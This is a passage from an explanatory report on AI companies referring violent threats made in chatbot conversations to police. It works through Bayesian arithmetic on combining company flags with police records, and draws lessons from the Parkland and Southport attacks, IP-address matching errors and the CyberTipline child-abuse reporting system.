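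The second referral, about six weeks later, did involve a threat against strangers. Before dawn on a Saturday, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The following night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

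Her explanation makes the threat harder to judge than the one in South Palm Beach, where the man sent photographs of guns to the woman he was threatening. People who write only to a chatbot may not expect anyone else to read it, and those they write about learn of the threat only because the company passes it on. Such messages can still describe real plans, as diaries sometimes do, so evidence from outside the chat becomes more important, such as whether the woman really had just acquired a gun.

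Brinsa does not object to either referral, but he complains that Anthropic has published what it may do without specifying who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold. OpenAI has at least published a test. Google and other large providers do not appear to have published comparable counts of referrals for violence, so the public record mostly covers these two companies.

In all four cases, the user reportedly named a target and mentioned a weapon or another way to kill. The cases therefore do not show how well reviewers judge the vaguer conversations that OpenAI's April criteria allow them to refer. Police records could help most with those referrals, which are also the most likely to be mistaken.

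### Mistaken referrals

No AI company appears to have publicly acknowledged referring a harmless user to the police over concerns about violence. This is poor evidence that such mistakes are rare, because police have little reason to announce a visit that found nothing. The person visited may not know that an AI company was involved, or may prefer not to tell a reporter.

The San Francisco user's case is the closest public example of a mistaken referral, and even that case is unclear. Police may decline to charge someone because he was joking or because they cannot prove he was serious. A referral can also be reasonable when the company makes it, even if the user would never have hurt anybody. To count mistakes, OpenAI and Anthropic would need to learn from police how each case ended, including those that officers closed after one conversation.

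## How much a second source can add: a worked calculation

How much a police record adds to an AI company's flag depends on how rare attackers are, how well the flag picks them out, and how much more often attackers have records than harmless people who trigger the same flag. Nobody has published these numbers for any chatbot, so the calculation below uses round numbers only to illustrate the arithmetic.

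### From one in a million to one in eleven

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 will carry out an attack. The base rate, meaning how common the feared outcome is in the population being screened, is then one in a million. The calculation is easier with odds, which compare the number of people who will attack with the number who won't. Here the odds are about 1 to 1,000,000.

Now suppose the company's software flags 50 of the attackers and 10,000 of the other users. The flag appears among half of the attackers and about one in 10,000 of everyone else, so it is 5,000 times as common among attackers. That number is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, needs only one multiplication when it is written in odds:

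odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 1,000,000 by 5,000 gives odds of 1 to 200. A head count gives the same ratio, with 50 attackers and 10,000 other users flagged. The flag's precision, the share of flagged users who are attackers, is 50 out of 10,050, or about 0.5%. Such a flag would be very selective, marking only one in 10,000 harmless users, but its precision is still low because there are so many harmless users.

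Next, police search their records for all the flagged users. Suppose they find a record for 40% of the flagged attackers and 2% of the others. The record's likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 2, or 20, so finding one raises the odds that a flagged user is an attacker from 1:200 to 1:10. That leaves 20 attackers and 200 harmless people, a precision of about 9%.

Checking records cuts the number of people officers have to look into from 10,050 to 220, of whom one in eleven is dangerous. But if officers act only on cases with a record, they miss the 30 flagged attackers who have none, as well as the 50 whom the software never flagged. They can miss fewer by using records to decide whom to check first and keeping the other cases open. Still, those cases include only 30 attackers among 9,830 people, or about 0.3%, and few police forces could investigate thousands of people at those odds.

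Precision also doesn't account for the loss of privacy. Because the police hold the records, the company has to give them 10,050 names to find the 220. In practice, reviewers would dismiss most flags before anything left the company, and OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter are those that remained after review. Good reviewers can raise the precision a great deal, but they read the same conversation as the software, so they are not a separate source.

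The result depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 100 million users were going to attack, and the flag and the records worked just as well, the final precision would be about 1%. With 1,000 attackers, it would be 50%.

### What studies of attackers can supply

Research on past attackers gives some basis for the illustrative 50% and 40%. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 180 people who carried out attacks that each killed or injured at least three people in the United States between 2016 and 2020. Two-thirds had made threats or other worrying statements beforehand. Sixty-four percent had a criminal history and another 12% had dealt with the police without being arrested, so about three-quarters had some earlier contact with police.

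Other studies find lower rates. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) used police files on 63 people who opened fire in public places. Of these, 56% had told or shown a third party that they intended to commit violence, which researchers call leakage, and 35% of the adults had a criminal conviction. The Secret Service's figure for criminal histories is higher partly because it includes arrests and charges. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) found leakage in 46.5% of 170 cases going back to 1966.

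The illustrative flag is probably generous, because most of these people did not leak their intentions online. Of the 79 shooters in Peterson and colleagues' data who leaked, 52 did so in person and only 10 online. But all these attacks happened before ChatGPT existed, and someone who would then have told a co-worker may now tell a chatbot.

The share of attackers with a record depends on how far back police look. In the Secret Service study, 41% of attackers had faced a charge in the five years before the attack, but only 19% had in the final year. A longer search finds more attackers, but also more harmless people with an old arrest.

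We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from any of these studies, because they include only attackers. Suppose 64% of flagged attackers have a criminal history. If 2% of flagged harmless users also have one, the likelihood ratio is 32 and the record is very informative, but if 64% of them do, the ratio is 1 and the record adds no information. The Secret Service's figure is compatible with either case. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn readers not to treat the behaviours they observed as predictors of violence.

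Twelve of the attackers in the Secret Service study had earlier lost a gun or a weapons licence, or had been under orders to give up a weapon, and nine of them later used firearms in their attacks. This doesn't mean that taking guns away fails three times out of four, because the study leaves out people whose guns were taken and who never attacked anyone.

Some samples are narrower still. *Cumulative and co-occurring strains among mass public shooting perpetrators* examines 175 shooters but includes only cases with confirmed leakage or other warning behaviour, so we cannot even use it to estimate how often attackers show such signs.

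The other half of the ratio is how common the same behavior is among ordinary people. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 adults in Britain, the United States and Western Europe and compared them with 125 terrorists who had acted alone. Of the 706 people who answered the sensitive questions directly, 12.8% said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. Even if every attacker had expressed the same desire, it would be less than eight times as common among attackers as in this sample. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 5,000 would have to detect something far rarer among ordinary people than an expressed desire to hurt others.

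In the same group, 2.6% reported a criminal conviction, which is close to the illustrative 2%. However, the calculation depends on the rate among harmless people whom the software has flagged, which could be much higher than the rate among the public. Even the public's rate is only roughly estimated, because the survey's respondents came from an online panel that did not represent the population, and some may have hidden their convictions. Clemmow and colleagues tried an indirect method of questioning that gave respondents more anonymity, but it produced impossible negative rates for 17 of 25 items, so they relied on the direct answers.

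### Three ways the gain shrinks

The illustrative precision of 9% assumes that the record is separate from the flag, that it belongs to the right person, and that an earlier flag did not lead the police to create it. The table shows what happens when each assumption fails.

| Illustrative case | Attackers left | Others left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Flag and a separate police record | 20 | 200 | 9% |
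| One crisis produces both flag and record | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1% of the others matched to a stranger's record | 20 | 300 | 6% |
| An earlier flag created the record | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

The biggest threat to the value of a genuine police record as a second source is a shared cause. For example, a man in a suicidal crisis who will never hurt anyone else writes dark messages to a chatbot, and the software flags him. The same week, his sister asks the police to check on him, and they open a file. The company and the police have worked separately, but both are reacting to the same crisis. If this happens often, flagged people who are harmless to others will have police records much more often than the general public. If 10% of them have records instead of 2%, the record's likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 4.

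There is some evidence for such a link among attackers. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who had received counselling had seven times the odds of leaking their plans, and that leakage was associated with being suicidal before the attack. They interpret leakage as mostly a cry for help. Their study doesn't directly cover harmless people, but distress probably leads some of them, too, to both confide in someone and come to official notice.

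A shared cause can also make records more common among the flagged attackers, which would offset some of the loss. If 60% of them had a record instead of 40%, and 10% of the others did, police would be left with 30 attackers and 1,000 others, a precision of about 3%. This is better than 2% but still far below 9%. An agency that wants to know how much its records help should therefore measure how often flagged people who prove harmless have one. Using the rate for the general population will overstate how much the records help, and the size of the error will vary between groups because some are more likely than others to have a police record.

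A police record adds no new evidence if the police opened it because of an earlier flag. Suppose the company refers all 10,050 flagged users to the police in spring, and the police open a file on each. In autumn the software flags the same people for the same kind of writing. Officers now find a record for everybody, attacker or not, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. An officer who mistakes these entries for ordinary police records and multiplies the odds by 20 will put the chance of an attack at 9% when it is still 0.5%.

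This is circular reporting, in which information returns through a different channel and looks like a new source. It is hard to detect if an entry no longer shows where its information came from, as could happen with the Brazilian warning that passed through the FBI.

A police file that began with a company's flag can still contain new evidence, such as a rifle and a map of a school that officers found when they visited the user. A second flag can also add information if it reflects a change in the user's behaviour, such as a move from violent stories to questions about a particular building's doors. To use either properly, an officer needs to know which parts of the file came from the company and which the police found themselves.

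### Matching an account to a person

In the table, wrong matches matter less than a shared cause, but only because the illustration assumes they are rare. Many accounts have no verified name, so linking records may have to rely on other details.

The simplest method is exact matching, which treats two records as the same person only if chosen details are identical. It works well with a phone number that the police already have on file. It fails when someone has changed their surname or a clerk has misspelled it, and it is dangerous when many people share the detail.

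Probabilistic matching weighs several details together and allows for small differences. It again uses Bayes' rule, with a likelihood ratio for each detail: how many times more often the detail agrees when two records belong to the same person than when they belong to different people. A match on a rare surname is therefore stronger evidence than a match on a common one.

Suppose a police database holds records on a million people, and one person in 10,000 has the user's full name. A search for the name alone returns about 100 people. If the company also has a date of birth, and there are roughly 20,000 plausible dates, the chance that any of those 100 shares it by coincidence is about one in 200. An officer can conclude almost nothing from a match on the name alone, but a record that matches both is very probably the user's, provided that the user gave their real date of birth.

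Showing officers weaker matches lets in more strangers' records, but requiring stronger matches means missing more records that belong to the user. Precision may stay the same even as more records are missed. If the search missed half of all records, for attackers and others alike, police would be left with 10 attackers and 100 others. Precision would still be 9%, but police would now pass over 40 of the 50 flagged attackers.

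If relatives or housemates share an account, even a correct match to the account holder may identify the wrong person as the writer. Investigators often use the IP address, the number used to route data across the internet. It usually leads to a particular router or phone, but several people may use the same router.

In *IP Address Resolution Errors*, Britain's commissioner for the interception of communications warned that a growing number of mistakes at this step had led police to arrest the wrong people for extremely serious crimes. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees official surveillance in Britain, later described the consequences of such errors in its report for 2017. In 11 cases, officers searched the wrong address or arrested someone unconnected with the investigation, and they arrested or interviewed 19 people. In seven more cases, police visited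 people who had no sustainable link to an investigation. In another six, officers were looking into the wrong address, which delayed welfare checks on people who might have been in danger.

Some of the causes were tiny. In one case a mother reported a sexualised online chat involving a young child and gave the suspect's username, but an official left a dot out of it when requesting the account data in 2013. IPCO found that everything investigators obtained afterwards concerned the wrong account. Police arrested an innocent man in 2016, and nobody reported the error to the watchdog until September 2017.

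Companies' data can also be wrong. IPCO describes another error in which a communications provider had stored customers' names with the wrong addresses. Police obtained search warrants in two investigations of child sexual abuse and arrested the occupant of one of the homes. IPCO's report for 2018 describes an error the following year, when officers investigating defamatory posts misread the data they had received and seized every internet device belonging to an innocent family.

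The best-documented American example of matching on names alone is a service that TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold to businesses. It checked their customers against a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court explained in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* that the company compared only first and last names, and marked anyone who shared both with a person on the list as a "potential match". Thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with somebody on the list.

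One of them was Sergio Ramirez, who tried to buy a car on credit in 2011 and learned at the dealership that his name was on a terrorist list. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) reports that his lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. The court allowed only 1,853 of them to claim damages, because TransUnion had sent their reports to outside businesses. It held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from a false alert that stayed in their files. People whom police wrongly link to a chatbot account might face the same obstacle if they sued in federal court before anyone had acted on the mistake.

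TransUnion could have ruled out many of these matches by comparing dates of birth. A police force that receives only a name from an AI company cannot do this, so it needs either more data from the company or a rule against treating a name match as corroboration.

### Records that lower concern, and missing records

A police record can also make a flag less alarming. Suppose officers visited a user after an earlier scare, read the manuscript of his thriller and established that he had no weapons. For illustration, say police have a note like this on 1% of flagged attackers and 4% of flagged harmless people. The note's likelihood ratio is then one quarter, so the odds of an attack fall from 1:200 to 1:800. The note may also spare the user another visit.

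Data from schools provide evidence that assessing a threat more closely can raise or lower the estimated chance of an attack. When a student makes a threat, many American schools have a team assess whether it is transient, such as an outburst of temper, or substantive, meaning serious enough to require protective action. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) followed 14,126 cases in Florida and found that 10.9% ended in an attack. For substantive threats, the figure was about a third. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of threat assessment in schools, gives the same study's figure for transient threats as 7%.

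A substantive classification multiplied the odds of an attack by about four, and a transient one multiplied them by about 0.6. A factor of four is useful but much smaller than the illustrative 20. It would raise a flag's precision from 0.5% to only about 2%. The comparison is rough because most of the school attacks were minor, with only 38 causing serious injury, and because the teams may have prevented some attacks by students they judged dangerous, which would make their judgments look less accurate than they were.

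School teams can learn things that a chat may not reveal, including whether a student has done anything to prepare. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* covers 77 adolescents who had threatened a massacre at school, of whom 60% had made no preparations and 18% had a clear intention to attack. A file that includes these details is far more useful than one that records only the threat.

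A reassuring record can be wrong or out of date. Daviess describes a Colorado student who killed another student and himself in 2013 after a school team had rated him a low-level risk. The team had not considered all the available information and did not adequately follow up on its safety plan. An officer who found only the rating would have been falsely reassured. The return of the seized guns might have misled an officer in Tumbler Ridge in the same way.

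Finding no record should reassure an officer very little. In the illustration, 60% of flagged attackers and 98% of other flagged users have no record, so an empty search has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 and lowers the precision from 0.5% to 0.3%. Finding a record has a much larger effect, multiplying the odds by 20. Silver and colleagues advise police against relying on either a criminal past or the lack of one.

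A dangerous person may have no police file for many reasons. The U.S. Secret Service found that 43% of the attackers it studied had committed crimes for which police had never contacted them. In the FBI's 63 cases, someone reported the shooter's worrying behaviour to police 41% of the time, but no bystander who learned of an intent to commit violence told police about it. This is a good argument for referrals by AI companies, which could supply the kind of information that police files most often lack.

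A call to the police may also leave no record that names the person it was about. In 2019 a 21-year-old man killed 23 people at a superstore with a rifle he had bought online. According to lawyers for his family, his mother had phoned the local police soon after the purchase, worried that he was too immature to own it. The officer told her that he could legally have the gun and did not ask for her name or her son's, so a search for him the next day would not have found her call.

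## Parkland and Southport: earlier reports that were on file and still closed

Officials received new reports about the future attackers before the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018 and the knife attack in Southport, England, in 2024. In both cases, they found an older report in their records but still closed the new one. Unlike Tumbler Ridge, these cases therefore offer evidence about whether officials act once they have linked the records.

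### Parkland: the FBI found the earlier tip

On 14 February 2018, Nikolas Cruz, a former student, shot dead 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School. *Statement of David Bowdich* (Bowdich, 2018), the FBI deputy director's written testimony to the Senate, describes two tips the bureau had received about him.

In the first report, emailed on 25 September 2017, a man in Mississippi said that someone using the name Nikolas Cruz had written on his YouTube page, "Im going to be a professional school shooter." An FBI agent interviewed the man and searched FBI databases and public websites. The FBI closed the lead on 11 October because it believed it could not identify the commenter. The username was the gunman's real name, but the agents had no other personal details. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairmen Gowdy and Goodlatte Release Key Takeaways from FBI Briefing* (2018),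 they could have asked YouTube for help but thought federal prosecutors were unlikely to agree.

On 5 January 2018 a close friend of the Cruz family phoned the FBI's tip line with information the agents had lacked. She identified Cruz, gave his age, and said that he had bought several weapons, had threatened his mother with a rifle and wanted to kill people. She was worried that he might shoot up a school, and said she had contacted the Parkland police.

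The operator searched the FBI's databases and found the closed lead from Mississippi. She talked to her supervisor, and they closed the case without sending it to a field office or the local police. Bowdich told members of Congress that the caller had given the FBI enough information to open an investigation, and that the operator had asked none of the standard follow-up questions.

Bowdich could not explain the decision, and nobody had documented the conversation between the operator and her supervisor. The Hill's *Deputy FBI director on Parkland shooting* reports that when asked about the failure to warn local police, he told senators, "I don't know why the call taker did not do so." WGCU News (2018) reported that in November the head of Florida's commission on the shooting was still pressing the FBI to send a witness.

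Workload may have contributed, although Bowdich did not offer it as an excuse. The tip line handled about 1.5 million calls and emails in 2017, more than 4,000 a day, with just over 160 staff. After the shooting, the FBI doubled the number of supervisory agents who reviewed tips.

### What people in Parkland knew

Education Week's *Parkland Shooting Investigation* (2018) reports that the local sheriff's office had responded to 49 calls involving Cruz or his address. Some of those calls may have concerned other people in the house, but in 2016 the office received a tip that he planned to shoot up the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Despite multiple warning signs and FBI tips, how did Fla. shooting happen* (2018) reports that the authorities received another call about him in 2017, less than three months before the attack, and that there was no evidence anyone had investigated it or filed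 a report.

Classmates had reported that Cruz was using a computer at school to look up guns and how to make a nail bomb. Some students said they had told an assistant principal about a threat to shoot up the school, but he denied that they had. Education Week reports that as many as 30 people had worrying information about Cruz that did not reach the authorities until after the shooting.

If the FBI had relayed the January call to local police, an officer could have compared it with the 2016 tip, which described the same kind of attack. The officer would also have learned that mental-health workers had evaluated Cruz several times and decided he was not a threat to himself or others. That might have been reassuring enough for the officer to take no further action after a visit. Bowdich said nobody will ever know whether an investigation would have prevented the shooting.

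The September tip failed mainly because the FBI could not link the comment to a person. By January the FBI had a name, a specific fear and an earlier threat, and its field offices could have investigated. But no one was responsible for the case, because only an operator and a supervisor at a call centre in West Virginia handled the call, and they could close it without telling anyone else.

### Southport: three referrals in 17 months

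On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, who was 17, attacked a children's dance and yoga class in Southport with a knife and killed three girls aged six to nine. His school had referred him three times, when he was 13 and 14, to Prevent, the UK programme for people thought to be at risk of radicalisation. Counter-terrorism police assess each referral and can pass the case to a panel called Channel if they think the person may need support. None of the three referrals reached the panel, on which police, councils, health services and other bodies decide together what to offer.

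Two official accounts explain why. The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) examines the police case notes, but its author was not allowed to interview the officers. The Southport Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Adrian Fulford, heard from them.

| Referral | What the school reported | What Prevent officers did | Why they closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | He had carried a knife to his previous school, searched for school shootings and made violent remarks. | Met other agencies twice and questioned him at home | No terrorism concern, and other agencies were helping him |
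| February 2021 | A pupil was worried by social media posts about the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi. | Emailed the school and looked for his accounts online | No sign of extremist ideology, and little information |
| April 2021 | He seemed to be looking up a London bombing and was keenly interested in the IRA and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. | Considered all three referrals and spoke to the school | No extreme views, and support was in place |

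The first referral was by far the most serious. Six days after the school made it, Rudakubana returned to his previous school with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife and attacked a pupil. The Prevent officer learned about the attack at a meeting with other agencies, where a detective said that it appeared to have been planned and that Rudakubana had said he meant to finish his victim off with the knife.

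When Prevent officers visited him in January 2020, he said his searches had been taken out of context and he had followed a link from a news article. The Home Office's reviewer thought this account lacked credibility and needed checking. His school had a record of his browsing on one day in November, but Prevent never obtained it. The inquiry later found that the record showed repeated searches for pictures of gory injuries and proved he had lied about his browsing. Prevent officers also closed the case without the results of a police examination of his devices, in which Merseyside Police had used only a few search terms.

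Counter Terrorism Policing North West (2025), the force responsible for the Prevent officers, accepts that the officers should have tried harder to get both sets of information and should have consulted its mental-health specialists. The officers knew the information existed, since the case was closed with a note that it could be reopened if anything came of the devices or the search history.

### How one closure led to the next

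In February 2021 someone misspelled the boy's surname when entering it in the case system. The case officer and the intelligence staff still found the first referral, but the supervisor who approved the closure could not. The assessment form listed his grievances, violent intent and capability as not evident, although he had attacked a pupil 14 months earlier.

In April there was a different misspelling, but staff found both earlier referrals and described them in the notes. An intelligence officer told the Southport Inquiry (2025) that he had considered them in his own assessment. The case officer apparently reused part of the February form, including the wrong date and the passage about Gaddafi, and again recorded no sign that the boy was capable of violence. The supervisor agreed to close the case on the ground that the previous concerns had been sufficiently addressed.

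Prevent had never received the browsing record or the results from the devices, but closing the first referral made an open question look like a reason for reassurance. An earlier decision to close a case is only someone's opinion of the evidence at the time. An officer who counts it as fresh evidence of safety will underestimate the risk, which is the reverse of circular reporting, where counting the same report twice exaggerates the risk.

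The number of referrals is a poor guide on its own, because a nervous school can report the same worry repeatedly. The same school sent all three referrals, and an officer suspected that the last was a "knee jerk" reaction to advice that it could refer the boy again. But each referral described different behaviour, even if the evidence in the second was weak. The case officer concluded that the boy had not written the posts about Gaddafi, whereas the inquiry's chronology attributes them to him.

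Assessing the reports cumulatively would have meant starting with the attack in 2019 and asking what each new report added to it. An interest in the IRA, though ordinary in a teenager who likes history, is more worrying in one who has searched for school shootings and carried out a planned assault. The Home Office's reviewer thought the first referral alone justified sending the case to Channel, and that the later ones should have led to closer scrutiny. Police have had a policy on multiple referrals since January 2023. In April 2026 the home secretary, Mahmood, told Parliament in *The Southport Inquiry* that someone senior must now approve the closure of a repeat referral.

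In January 2021, less than three weeks before the second referral, the boy assaulted his father. Two council services recorded the assault but did not tell anyone outside the council. Both then received copies of the February referral and took no action. Their staff could have connected the assault to the counter-terrorism referral, but the Prevent officers deciding what to do about the boy had no access to the record of the assault.

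### Violence without an ideology

Prevent officers repeatedly found that Rudakubana had no terrorist ideology, but the rules did not clearly exclude him. In June 2019 the Home Office and counter-terrorism police had sent Prevent staff a letter about people whose ideology was mixed, unclear or unstable, including those obsessed with massacres or extreme violence but with no particular target group. The reviewer thought this might have described him, but acknowledged that some people found the letter ambiguous. The reviewer also could not establish whether the officers knew what it said.

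Police jargon may have added to the confusion. Intelligence staff used the phrase "CT/DE relevant", short for counter-terrorism and domestic extremism, to decide whether information belonged on a particular database. Prevent officers used nearly the same words when they closed cases. The reviewer suspected that these officers had mistaken a decision about filing for a judgement about risk. Counter Terrorism Policing North West replies that its officers knew the decision was theirs, and that in December 2019 the case officer chose not to inform the Channel team even though the intelligence assessment had suggested it. This is a good answer for the first referral, but it makes the officer more responsible for the mistake.

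Officials had made a similar decision before the 2021 murders in Plymouth. The journal article *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* reports that someone had proposed referring that attacker to Prevent too, but that officials did not consider him a terrorism risk because he had no clear ideology. The problem was therefore wider than one team in north-west England. The Southport inquiry accepted that uncertainty about such cases was a significant factor, but still called the rejection of the first referral "simply the wrong decision", according to Newswav's *Southport killer’s parents ‘bear considerable blame’ for ‘preventable’ attack, damning report finds*.

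Since April 2024, Prevent has had a category for fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026) says the department has also published principles clarifying when to refer people who pose a risk but have no clear ideology. Wider criteria will bring in more people who would never hurt anyone, and the reviewer warned against widening Prevent so far that it takes in everyone with complex needs. The inquiry's findings on autism show how hard it is to judge who is dangerous. It found that agencies had used Rudakubana's autism to excuse his behaviour when, in his case, it increased the danger, but it also said that linking autism with violence in general would be entirely wrong.

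Even if the police had sent him to Channel, he and his parents could have refused its help. The Home Office (2025) told the inquiry that the effect of a referral would have depended partly on the evidence about consent and on how the family had dealt with other services. That evidence is not encouraging, since he missed many appointments and his father was often hostile to the professionals involved. Prevent can also fail with people it takes on. *Lessons for Prevent*, a 2025 review by the lawyer David Anderson, also examines Ali Harbi Ali, whom Prevent took on after his school referred him in 2014. Ali murdered the member of Parliament David Amess seven years later.

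### A boy no agency was responsible for

The best opportunity to use Rudakubana's history came after Prevent had closed all three referrals. On 17 March 2022 he went missing from home, and police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone and had thought about using poison. The two constables were still on probation and knew very little about his past. They put his behaviour down to mental-health problems and did not arrest him.

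The inquiry concluded that officers with even a roughly adequate knowledge of his history would have arrested him and very probably searched his home. They would then have found the seeds he had bought to make the poison ricin, and terrorist material on his computer. This finding is the strongest evidence from either attack for combining records. The police could already arrest someone for carrying a knife, but they lacked the information that would have led them to do so.

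At most other times, agencies had shared enough information to see that he was dangerous. Police, schools, health workers and social workers had discussed him at the same meetings in December 2019 and January 2020. The inquiry found that they then treated their responsibility as over once they had passed the case to somebody else. Lancashire police considered their job done after telling the council's safeguarding hub. A specialist mental-health service closed his case without a structured assessment of the danger he posed to others.

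Information also got lost as it passed between organizations. The youth justice service rated his risk of causing serious harm as medium in March 2020, apparently without knowing he had said that he meant to use the knives he carried. By December it had reduced the rating to low. When he changed schools in 2022, his old school sent his file to the new one, but nobody there opened it until after the attack.

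No agency's remit covered the risk. Prevent dealt with terrorism, child protection dealt mainly with harm to the child, and the arrangements for monitoring dangerous offenders mostly covered people with serious convictions. Fulford called the failure to take responsibility the most important conclusion of his report. The inquiry's second phase will consider putting a single agency in charge of such cases. It is due to report in spring 2027, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southport Inquiry finds fundamental failure by any organisation or multi-agency arrangement*.

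England's Children's Commissioner has proposed sending referrals through a local multi-agency team before they reach Prevent. That might have helped a boy who did not fit Prevent's criteria, but only if the team had kept responsibility for his case. The council's safeguarding hub already brought agencies together, and it also passed him on.

### Hindsight

People who review an attack already know who did it, so they can easily pick out the records that point to the attacker and overlook the reassuring ones. Bob Gualtieri, the sheriff who led Florida's commission, told Education Week that "in the aggregate, it was obvious" that Cruz's behaviour was escalating. Gualtieri had the whole record in front of him, while the FBI operator had one phone call and one old YouTube comment, on a line that received thousands of tips a day.

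In a related argument to the inquiry, Counter Terrorism Policing North West pointed out that Prevent officers had largely followed the policies of the time, and that earlier reviewers had worked quickly without speaking to the officers. It also warned against assuming that Prevent should have managed the boy merely because it was the best-known programme. The complaint about the reviewers is much weaker now that the inquiry has questioned the officers and still found that they made the wrong decision. The point about Prevent is stronger, since Fulford himself did not think any existing programme was a perfect fit.

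The best check on hindsight would be a count of similar reports that officials closed and that no violence followed. Bowdich gave only the total number of tips, most of which presumably had nothing to do with school shootings. The Home Office's reviewer explained that the department could not see Prevent referrals that police had closed before the Channel stage, so it could not study repeat referrals like Rudakubana's. Without such a count, nobody can work out how often a file like his belongs to someone who will attack. The probability calculation for AI companies' warnings lacks the same kind of count.

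Still, some decisions can be judged on what officials knew at the time. Closing the YouTube lead was defensible if the agents had no way to identify the writer, but they closed it without asking YouTube. The posts about Gaddafi were weak evidence by themselves. The call about Cruz was stronger evidence because the caller described his guns, his wish to kill and a possible target. Closing the first Prevent referral before completing two important checks would have been a mistake even if the boy had never hurt anyone again.

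His school had also emailed a police officer the day before it made that referral, warning of "potential for a serious incident" if he did not get the right support.

Claims about prevention need more caution. The inquiry considers it highly likely that the Southport attack would not have happened if suitable arrangements and reasonable resources had been in place from December 2019. That judgement covers almost five years and assumes a system that did not exist. The inquiry's conclusion about the bus is easier to accept because it depends only on an arrest police could have made that day and a search of one house.

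## Child-abuse reports to the CyberTipline

Since 1998, the United States has had a national system, the CyberTipline, that passes reports of child sexual exploitation to the police, including companies' warnings about their users. The nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. OpenAI's referrals over violence number only in the hundreds, so the CyberTipline shows much more about what can go wrong once reporting becomes routine.

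### A duty to report but not to search

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), 18 U.S.C. 2258A, requires a provider to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, which means communicating with a child online in order to abuse or abduct them. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

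No provider has to look for abuse material. Google scans its users' files voluntarily, and a company that never scans rarely knows of anything to report.

The law does not specify what a report must contain either. NCMEC's policy paper *Briefly* criticises some companies for reporting only that an offence occurred, with no details about the user or the conduct. Another section of the law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, shields providers from most legal claims over their reports. A company therefore risks a large fine for not reporting but very little for sending a useless report, an imbalance that banks also face.

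### From an upload to a conviction

*United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, follows one case through the whole system. Google keeps a database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of abuse videos that its staff have viewed. In October 2020, its software found that videos in Johnson's Google Drive account matched some of these hashes. Google sent NCMEC 19 reports covering about 220 files without anyone at the company looking at Johnson's files first.

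NCMEC's computers added the results of an automated check and forwarded everything to a task force in northern Virginia, one of dozens of Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. These task forces receive most of the American reports and can investigate them, close them or hand them to local police. The Virginia task force passed the case to the Washington police, where a detective first read the reports in December. He obtained warrants for Johnson's Drive account and then for Johnson's home, and officers arrested Johnson in October 2021, a year after the first match. A jury convicted him, and he is serving a 90-month sentence.

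Much of NCMEC's work is finding out where a user is so that it can choose a police force to receive the report. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, 9% concerned users inside it, and 14% had no known origin.

NCMEC also compares files with those it has received before. Its analysts label new images with details such as the child's estimated age and any violence, and software then recognises later copies. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025 were unique. NCMEC has received pictures of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Recognising copies lets analysts concentrate on new images, which may show a child who is still being abused. In 2025 NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent, about one in 400.

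A report usually becomes less urgent if its image matches one that is decades old and shows a child police found long ago. If the same user appears in reports from two unrelated companies, both reports may become more urgent. Johnson's 19 reports, however, all came from one company's scan of one account, so they amounted to one source.

### Files that police may not open

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own initiative. Under the private-search doctrine, police do not need a warrant to examine what a private party has already seen. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1984 to a package that FedEx employees had opened before federal agents looked inside.

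The doctrine limits NCMEC because a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a 2024 study, describes the consequences. If nobody at a company has viewed a file, NCMEC does not open it either. It also avoids telling companies what to look for or report, because a court might then treat them as government agents and their scans as illegal searches. NCMEC is reluctant to write down advice on good reporting, so new staff at a platform have to learn from other companies.

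In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that police need a warrant to open a reported file if the company's software matched it but no employee viewed it. Courts have since disagreed on this question.

| Court | Case | Must police get a warrant to open a matched file that nobody at the company viewed? |
|---|---|---|
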